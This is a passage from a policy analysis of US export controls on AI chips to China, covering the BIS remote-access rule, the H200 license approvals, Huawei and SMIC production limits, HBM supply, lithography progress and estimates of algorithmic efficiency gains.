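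The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. The operator can use the exemption only if the system does nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that systems generating new content don't qualify.

A separate provision, aimed mainly at smuggling, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between preapproved entities.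 Chips going to the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 rule.

The US government also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

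### Where the rule could leak

The widest gap is in the United States. Chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so the rule doesn't cover computing power rented there, as National Law Review points out. A company in Texas can therefore rent chips to a Chinese customer without a licence, though an exporter would need one to send 758 H100s to Malaysia for the same customer. Zakaria estimates that the United States has more than 30 million H100e. A Chinese developer would need to rent only about 3 per cent of that to replace everything it might lose in Southeast Asia. American cloud companies may refuse such customers, and US authorities could watch them more easily than they can watch a data centre in Johor.

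A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of many unconnected operators abroad. This wouldn't help much with training a leading model, since a job that takes 100,000 H100s one month would take 757 of them eleven years. If the company joined its rentals into one system, BIS could count them as linked, although an operator might not know about the others. Running a finished model for users is easier to split across sites, because each request needs only a small group of chips. But replacing a million H100e with such rentals would take more than 1,300 separate sites. Small rentals are therefore more useful to universities and start-ups than to Alibaba.

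The recommender exemption is harder to police. The chips that rank videos can also train language models, and a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs to do both. If it rented 20,000 chips for recommendations and used them for language models at night, it would break the rule, but an inspector who counted the chips would find none missing. The operator would have to monitor what its tenant was running to detect the violation, but it depends on that tenant for part of its revenue.

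The penalty for missing the 90-day deadline is also weak for some operators. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that has finished building and could run its existing chips for several more years.

BIS may also have gone beyond its legal authority. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate access to chips over the internet. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House passed the bill partly because many people saw a gap in BIS's powers, but the bill never became law. A court that ruled against BIS might still leave most of the rule in place, since nobody doubts that the agency can require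 a licence for shipping a chip. The provisions covering chips already abroad are most at risk.

The rule has had an early effect despite these gaps. The Straits Times reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At $35,000 per chip, the loan would buy about 14,000 H100s, or eighteen times the threshold. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Executives may be glad to blame the rule for delays, so the suspended deliveries and the paused loan are better evidence than their remarks.

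### Licensed sales: from the H20 to the H200

The US government had begun to allow more direct sales even before BIS restricted rentals. It first reversed its policy on the H20, which BIS restricted in April 2025 and allowed again by August in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

Beijing then blocked H20 imports and told Chinese technology companies to prioritize domestic chips such as Huawei's. Some analysts thought it was holding out for better chips. If so, it succeeded in December, when President Trump approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

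This time the US government's share was to be 25 per cent. Since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the plan was to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for testing and collect the money as an import duty before sending them on to China. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security caps a product's shipments to China at half its US volume. CNAS estimated that this would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

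Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the scale of the approvals public on 19 November 2026 by releasing licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter. The committee also says Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts in its sales.

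Outlook India reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The department says its January rule added significant national security requirements.

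An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the approved chips would have supplied roughly 880,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025. It would have increased the stock inside China by nearly half, and the full 3.4 million would have almost tripled it.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing had told companies to buy the H200 only when necessary. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping the chip to China. The records therefore show how much control the US government was willing to give up, but are little evidence of how many chips China gained.

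The fee gave the government a large financial interest in these sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the approved sales would have been worth about $26 billion and the government's 25% share about $6.6 billion, more than fifty times the 2026 budget of the BIS unit that enforces export controls.

### The argument over selling

Supporters of sales, with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang long among the most vocal, want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips. A developer that can buy an H200 has less reason to rewrite its software for a Huawei chip. By the same logic as limit pricing, the sales leave Huawei with fewer orders and less of the experience that would make its next chip cheaper.

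The 25 per cent fee works against this strategy. In the earlier example, a country could make its own chips for $30,000 each. A foreign seller that needed at least $24,000 per chip could undercut that price. But if the government took a quarter of the proceeds, the seller would have to charge $32,000 to be left with $24,000, and the country would do better to build the factory.

Customers also become dependent only if they expect the supply to continue. In less than two years, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again, and then approved the H200, which Nvidia later stopped shipping. Chinese companies also learnt that BIS considers some of their rentals to have been illegal since 2023. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told The Straits Times that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". A company that doesn't trust the supply to last may buy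 American chips whenever it can and still pay for a Chinese alternative.

The second argument for selling is that foreign customers pay for American research. In comments to BIS, SIA (2024), the US chip industry's trade association, said that overseas markets make up more than 80 per cent of American semiconductor sales and that companies need the income to stay ahead. The association represents companies that want to make these sales, and its figure covers every foreign market, including many that the US government does not want to close. The argument is most convincing for a company that can't replace its Chinese customers. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of its output to buyers outside China, so losing China costs it less research money than the lost orders suggest. The chips it sends to China may also leave fewer for American buyers.

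Opponents of the sales reply that China will build its own chips whatever Washington sells it. They argue that imports only help Chinese developers through the years when domestic chips are worst. Beijing's limits on purchases support this argument, because a government that refuses chips it could buy doesn't intend to stay dependent on imports. The chips also can't be recalled once sold, and some could end up with the Chinese military or in Russia.

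Rental is a middle course that neither side discusses much. If American companies owned the data centres, Chinese developers would depend on American chips and Washington could still cut them off. But until then the developers would get the same computing power as if they had bought the chips, and they could keep every model they trained. The November rule mostly removes this option abroad, because it has no general exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

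### Do imports replace Chinese chips?

Much of the disagreement is about what Chinese buyers would do without imports. If an imported chip replaces a Chinese one, the sale adds little to China's compute, and Huawei or one of its competitors loses an order. If the buyer would otherwise have bought no chip, the sale adds the imported chip's full computing power and barely affects Chinese manufacturers.

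Suppose Chinese firms have made one million chips so far and would make another million next year without imports. Suppose also that unit costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that all chips are equally powerful. The table shows the effect of importing 880,000 chips under these assumptions.

| Share of imports that replace Chinese chips | Extra chips in China | Chinese unit cost after a year, compared with today |
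|---|---|---|
| 0% | 880,000 | 80% |
| 25% | 660,000 | 83% |
| 90% | 88,000 | 94% |

If 25 per cent of imported chips replace domestic ones, US sales give China 660,000 extra chips and slow the fall in Chinese costs by only three percentage points. If 90 per cent do, China gains few extra chips and its manufacturers lose most of a year's progress. Selling chips can therefore keep China dependent only if imports mostly replace domestic production.

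Chinese manufacturers' order books would show which case is closer to the truth. If the manufacturers have long waiting lists and no unsold stock even when imports are flowing, something other than demand limits their output, such as a shortage of memory or production machines, and imports replace almost no Chinese sales. If unsold Chinese chips pile up whenever Washington relaxes its rules, imports replace many Chinese sales. The H20 ban of April 2025 offers only limited evidence, because Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips would have raised domestic orders in the later months even without the ban.

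The November rule may provide a better test, since it cuts off a large supply of foreign compute at a known date. Orders for Chinese chips should rise whether weak demand or limited manufacturing capacity has been holding back output. If output also rises well beyond what manufacturers had planned, weak demand was the limit, and denial has sped up production of Chinese substitutes. If output stays on its planned path while prices climb, manufacturers were already making all they could, and selling H200s to China would mostly have added to its computing power. New production lines take time to build, so the answer may not be clear before 2028.

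## Building substitute chips

The November rule on remote access leaves Chinese developers more dependent on chips made in China. Customs officers cannot stop those chips, so a holder has to withhold the machines, memory and manufacturing services needed to make them.

An AI chip needs working dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and enough memory to go beside them. Output is the smaller of

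wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

and the number of chips for which memory exists. Yield is the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 80 dies each, 40 per cent of the dies work, and each chip needs two. That is enough for 160,000 chips. If there is memory for only 50,000, the country makes 50,000. Doubling the yield would provide dies for 320,000 chips and add nothing to output. A holder therefore gains most by restricting whichever part is scarcer, and that can change from year to year.

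### Huawei's designs and their software

Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce, according to Epoch AI. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion. At 8 bits, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is four years behind. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would then come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The lag would stay at about four years, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027.

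The comparison looked better for Huawei on price until recently. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and found that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) reports that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. At that price, the B300 offers nearly six times as much computing per dollar.

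Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its next system connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Huawei's Xu conceded that a single Ascend could not match an Nvidia chip but called the company's clusters the most powerful in the world, according to IEEE ComSoc, which also points to their power consumption. On paper, 8,192 Ascends match about 1,200 B300s in 4-bit speed. They will often deliver less, because chips at opposite ends of the system share network links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how serious the slowdown is.

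Software also affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced responses almost five times as fast with one serving program as with another. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia.

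The software gap could close faster than the hardware gap. Chinese labs that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to find and fix faults in Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei has published much of the code so that they can. According to TrendForce, DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, mainly to run models for users. Running models is easier than training them, so the plan does not show that Huawei has solved the training problem that stopped R2.

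### Fabrication without EUV

A fab prints circuits by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use DUV light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, but even these cannot print parallel lines much closer than about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure.

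SMIC gets finer lines through multiple patterning. To put lines 40 nanometres apart, a fab can:

1. print every other line and etch the pattern into the wafer;
2. coat the wafer again;
3. print the missing lines in the gaps with a second mask, and etch those.

Finer lines require more rounds of patterning. Each round adds to the risk that a particle will ruin a die, and the new lines must be within a few nanometres of their intended position or they may touch their neighbours. Some methods form the extra lines along the edges of the first ones, which reduces misalignment but adds other steps.

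Printing each layer in several rounds lowers the yield, because every round spoils some dies. In a hypothetical chip with 20 fine layers, where each round spoils 1 per cent of the dies, 82 per cent survive with one round per layer but only 45 per cent with four. Insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the real yield from this approach at about 40 per cent, against the usual 80. The extra rounds also take up machine time, so a fab with a fixed number of DUV machines processes fewer wafers.

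Large dies make the problem worse because they are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 per cent would work at 800 square millimetres. The same method gives a yield of 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres and 35 per cent at 400. Huawei cut its die size by almost exactly that much between its 910C and 950 chips, probably because the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

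TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC's latest process, N+3, was good enough for phones but would not be viable for large AI chips because too few would work. Epoch AI nevertheless says Huawei uses N+3 for the Ascend 950. Low yield may be tolerable because the silicon accounts for a small part of an AI chip's price. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, enough for 28 two-die chips at 40 per cent yield. If SMIC charged $20,000 per wafer, the dies would cost about $700 per chip. Even at 10 per cent yield, they would cost less than $3,000 per chip, and the chip is priced at $35,000.

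The number of chips is a bigger worry than their cost, and the evidence on it conflicts. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 28 chips per wafer, all the Ascend 950s Epoch AI expects this year would need about 38,000 wafers, less than one month's capacity. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Phone chips use some of those wafers, but probably not enough to explain the shortage. Either SMIC has less usable capacity than SemiAnalysis forecast, or its yield on AI chips is far below 40 per cent.

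SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore come from wafers SMIC started before May, when it had less capacity.

SMIC's N+3 process puts about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. That density falls between those of TSMC's 7-nanometre process of 2018 and its 5-nanometre process of 2020, so SMIC is roughly six years behind. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips is twice as dense as N+3, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown which found that SMIC had improved its density but remained well behind on efficiency. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein,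 told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

### Memory

CXMT is China's main producer of the memory dies that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the best. TrendForce reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities and plans to expand in 2027. SK Hynix started volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is at least two and a half years behind, and much further behind on volume.

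China relied on stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make AI chips in 2025. Before US restrictions began in December 2024, its companies had collected 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the restrictions and their start. The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and the stacks shipped in that month were enough for roughly 860,000, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

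Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reports that the company expects to ship the same number. The split into H100e in the table is calculated from Epoch AI's total and the speed of the Ascend 950.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
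| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43 per cent of Huawei's computing output this year relies on foreign memory, most of it from supplies that Epoch AI expects to run out. The figures for smuggled high-bandwidth memory are especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It calls the result highly speculative.

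Huawei avoided the need for HBM in the 950PR by building it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text. That stage needs a lot of calculation but relatively little memory speed. HBM may not be the only bottleneck, though. The 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by September, so customers clearly wanted more of the chips. Since the chip needs no HBM, something else must be limiting its supply, perhaps SMIC's wafers or the slower memory it uses instead. Epoch AI accepts that wafers or packaging could run short first, in which case its forecasts for later years are upper limits.

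Those forecasts are already low. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 while the computing ratio rises to 9, leaving a gap of about 100 times. More memory alone would then help Huawei much less. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China itself supplies, worth more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

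Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China devotes 600,000 wafers a month to HBM and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Nvidia will make 23 million in 2026, so Huawei would still trail by more than four years in output. But Huawei's output for the year would be about half of what the United States has in total today, which may be enough for many of the uses a holder worries about.

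### Packaging and stacked chips

Packaging is the stage of chipmaking where China is strongest. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei's plans depend on these companies. SMIC's next process will add only about 20 per cent to transistor density, so most of the fourfold gain that Huawei promises by 2028 has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

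After that, Huawei intends to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. According to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, a phone chip made this way is already in mass production, with 53.5 per cent more transistors per unit of area. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and the figures are Huawei's own.

Phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips. If 70 per cent of phone dies work and the fab bonds whole wafers together, about half of the two-die stacks will work. For 800-square-millimetre AI dies at 12 per cent yield, the figure is just over 1 per cent. A fab can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers. AI chips are also harder to stack because they give off far more heat. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, while Epoch AI expects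 Nvidia to stack dies from a much finer process in 2028.

Most of the bonding equipment is outside US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The machines that make vertical connections through the silicon are partly controlled, and these machines matter more for stacks of three or more layers.

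### Lithography machines

China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company formed in 2023. The company reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are still far from matching ASML's. TrendForce (2026) reports that some critical parts still come from Japan. Chinese fabs already have at least 340 DUV machines, so the roughly 25 planned for those two years would add about 7 per cent.

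EUV is much further off. A Reuters investigation, summarised by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, revealed that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills most of a factory floor and uses parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei's Richard Yu has since confirmed that China is developing EUV machines, without giving a date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

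A machine for mass production also needs a bright, reliable light source and extremely precise mirrors. In October a Chinese start-up, Langdao, showed a source that it said produced more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to measure power where the light is created, while ASML measures it after some has been lost. Chinese mirrors also remain less precise than those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

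ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers started volume production with EUV in 2019. If China took the same thirteen years from the Shenzhen prototype, it would reach volume production in 2038. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* also uses ASML's record and predicts commercial immersion DUV in the mid-2030s and commercial EUV in the late 2030s. Aishengna's first machines may already make the DUV date look too late, although the five machines still await further tests and are not yet a commercial product. A follower can move faster than a pioneer because it knows which approach works and can take old machines apart. But Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, notes in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon never succeeded with EUV despite their long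 experience in lithography. He considers a Chinese machine for high-volume production unlikely within ten years.

### China's output beside its other sources

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output agree more on the number of chips than on their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei had enough dies for 805,000 Ascend 910Cs a year but not enough HBM, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. At about 0.8 H100e each, 800,000 910Cs would equal roughly 630,000 H100e. The real total was lower because some of Huawei's chips were an older model.

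The estimates for 2026 differ more. SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT's memory would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects only about 121,000 H100e from Chinese HBM but adds three times as much from the 950PR, which doesn't need any. Its total for Huawei, including chips made with foreign memory, is 880,000 H100e. If Huawei makes 80 per cent of Chinese AI compute, China's output in 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100e. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, although Tom's Hardware points out that it depends on the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei.

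| Source | H100e | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | under 630,000 | 2025 |
| All Chinese production | about 1.1 million | 2026 |
| Imported H20s | 220,000 | up to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | up to end of 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | 880,000 approved, few delivered | approvals to May 2026 |
| Rented in Southeast Asia | almost 1 million | stock in October 2026 |
| Nvidia's production | 23 million | 2026 |
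| US stock | more than 30 million | October 2026 |

The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's median, and the two stocks are Aqib Zakaria's rough numbers. On these estimates, Chinese fabs using foreign parts supply more compute in 2026 than smugglers had brought in, in total, by the end of 2025. That output is still less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's, without counting other American chip designers.

Before the November rule took effect, Chinese chipmakers could apparently sell all they produced. Huawei raised its quote for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, and even the older 910C became more expensive during the year. Higher memory prices explain some of these increases, but Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, also gave ByteDance chips it had meant to keep for itself, which it would not have done if it were short of customers. More H200s would therefore have added mostly to China's compute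 and taken few orders from Huawei.

### Leaks in the equipment controls

Chinese fabs bought machines while they still could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, and its stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, Hindustan Times reports. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A ban on new sales now would have little effect on them before about 2029.

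Many of these purchases were legal. The US and its allies denied some advanced DUV machines only to named Chinese companies, so suppliers could sell the same machines to others. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* describes substitute companies that received equipment before the US restricted them. Huawei's sale of Honor exposed the same weakness in the Entity List. The committee also found that every major toolmaker it studied more than doubled its share of revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024.

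Huawei also obtained dies from TSMC, despite controls meant to prevent this. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip firm. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Assuming a price of $10,000 per wafer, with 80 dies on each and half of them working, the purchase would yield two million usable dies, enough for a million 910Cs. It may therefore have supplied more than a year of Huawei's production. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the remaining dies to run out within nine months, so this source should matter much less from now on.

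Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so whoever controls their servicing keeps some control over them after a sale. IO+ reports that without ASML's engineers and parts, yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban such servicing at SMIC, CXMT and other named firms, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT makes memory with the same kind of machine that SMIC uses to make processors, so a servicing ban would reduce both the memory and processor numbers in the output formula.

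It would also be hard to repeat. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that Aishengna would hire ASML's local staff, dismantle machines it had never been allowed to open, and learn from their data. Chinese fabs would lose output within two years.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics say the controls backfire by giving China a reason to build chips it would otherwise buy. Defenders usually reply that China was going to build them anyway.

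China was trying to replace foreign technology before the United States imposed broad chip export controls in October 2022. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for China to make 70 per cent of its core components and materials by 2025. The memory-chip maker CXMT dates from 2016, according to SemiAnalysis. The state's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. The fund's fundraising was therefore growing fast before the controls and grew somewhat faster afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the fund covers only part of the state's support, and the United States had begun restricting Chinese technology companies before the 2019 round.

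The behaviour of Chinese fabs changed more than the size of the fund did. Before the controls, a fab had little reason to risk its yield on an untried Chinese machine. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had worked on lithography since 2002 without bringing an immersion machine into volume production. Aishengna, which absorbed that company's team after 2022, started production within three years of being founded. Washington left bonding machines mostly uncontrolled, and fabs still import them, which suggests that they buy abroad when they can. But the Chinese firm Naura introduced a rival bonding machine in March 2026.

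Funding does not guarantee that China can make its own chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* casts doubt on whether an announced $43 billion for domestic EUV will be well spent, because political backing tends to create duplicate projects and keep failing ones going. In March 2026, senior figures from the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC and Naura described the country's equipment industry as small, fragmented and weak.

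In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* similarly quotes observers who say that substitution will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, relaxing the rules would temporarily increase foreign toolmakers' sales but would not keep China dependent. But Beijing has an obvious interest in making the controls look futile.

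Controls can be worth having even if they speed up substitution. Suppose China would have its own EUV machines in 2045 if it could import them, and controls bring that forward to 2035. The holder loses the influence it would have had from 2035 to 2045. But until 2035, Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, instead of as many as they could afford. A holder that mainly cares about the next decade should therefore choose controls.

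The case for DUV controls is weaker, because a Chinese substitute is closer and the fabs have stockpiled equipment. A broad ban would also hurt chip buyers outside AI, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It would also reduce the revenue that ASML and other toolmakers use for research. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

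### Nvidia's rivals among its own customers

Nvidia also holds control over AI chips, and Google and Amazon are building substitutes for its products. They don't face Huawei's constraints, so they can use TSMC's best processes and buy HBM from all three leading suppliers. Google already links up to 9,216 of its chips in a single system, slightly more than the 8,192 in Huawei's next system. In October 2025 Anthropic, which competes with Google in AI models, agreed to use up to a million Google chips.

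Epoch AI's forecasts assume that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM will fall from 52 per cent in 2026 to 44 per cent in 2027. That would leave more memory for Google, Amazon and AMD. But memory share is only a rough guide to sales, since some chips need more memory than others.

Rivals such as Google and Amazon make customers less dependent on Nvidia, but they don't weaken US control over China's access to AI chips. US export rules apply to any chip above the performance thresholds, whoever designed it, and Google's chips need the same foreign fabs and memory as Nvidia's. Competition among American designers could even reduce the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that reaches China, by giving Samsung and SK Hynix more lawful buyers willing to pay high prices. Relying on the same suppliers as Nvidia also limits how quickly Google or Amazon can take its place. If Nvidia raised its prices,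 they would have to wait for TSMC and the memory makers to expand, or outbid Nvidia for their existing output.

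## Doing more with less compute, and how far rivals trail

A developer that cannot get more chips can still find ways to train a better model on the ones it has. These gains are the efficiency term in the formula for a rival's effective compute. Researchers call them algorithmic progress, although some come from better training data.

### How fast the savings grow

The simplest way to measure the yearly gain in efficiency is to pick a benchmark score, find the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and see how fast that amount falls. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the estimate usually relies on only a handful of models, and one unusual model can skew it.

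Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, where OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and its GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Models within one family of Meta's Llama share the same methods but differ in compute, so comparing them gives *k*, which averaged 0.168 over three families. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so methods improved about sixfold a year.

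This answer depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues had to estimate from twelve models. Two of the three Llama families imply yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, but the third implies twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. A 2024 paper by Ho and others found a threefold yearly gain for language models between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averaged them.

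| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | most capable models, mostly first stage | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | all training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, overall guess | followers catching up | 20 | 2–200 |
| Scher, measured | followers catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | |

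The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and maths tests.

Another difference is that Scher measured how quickly followers can reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. Followers know the capability is possible and can use the leader's models to produce training data. His figure is therefore more relevant to a holder worried about a rival, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leader is advancing.

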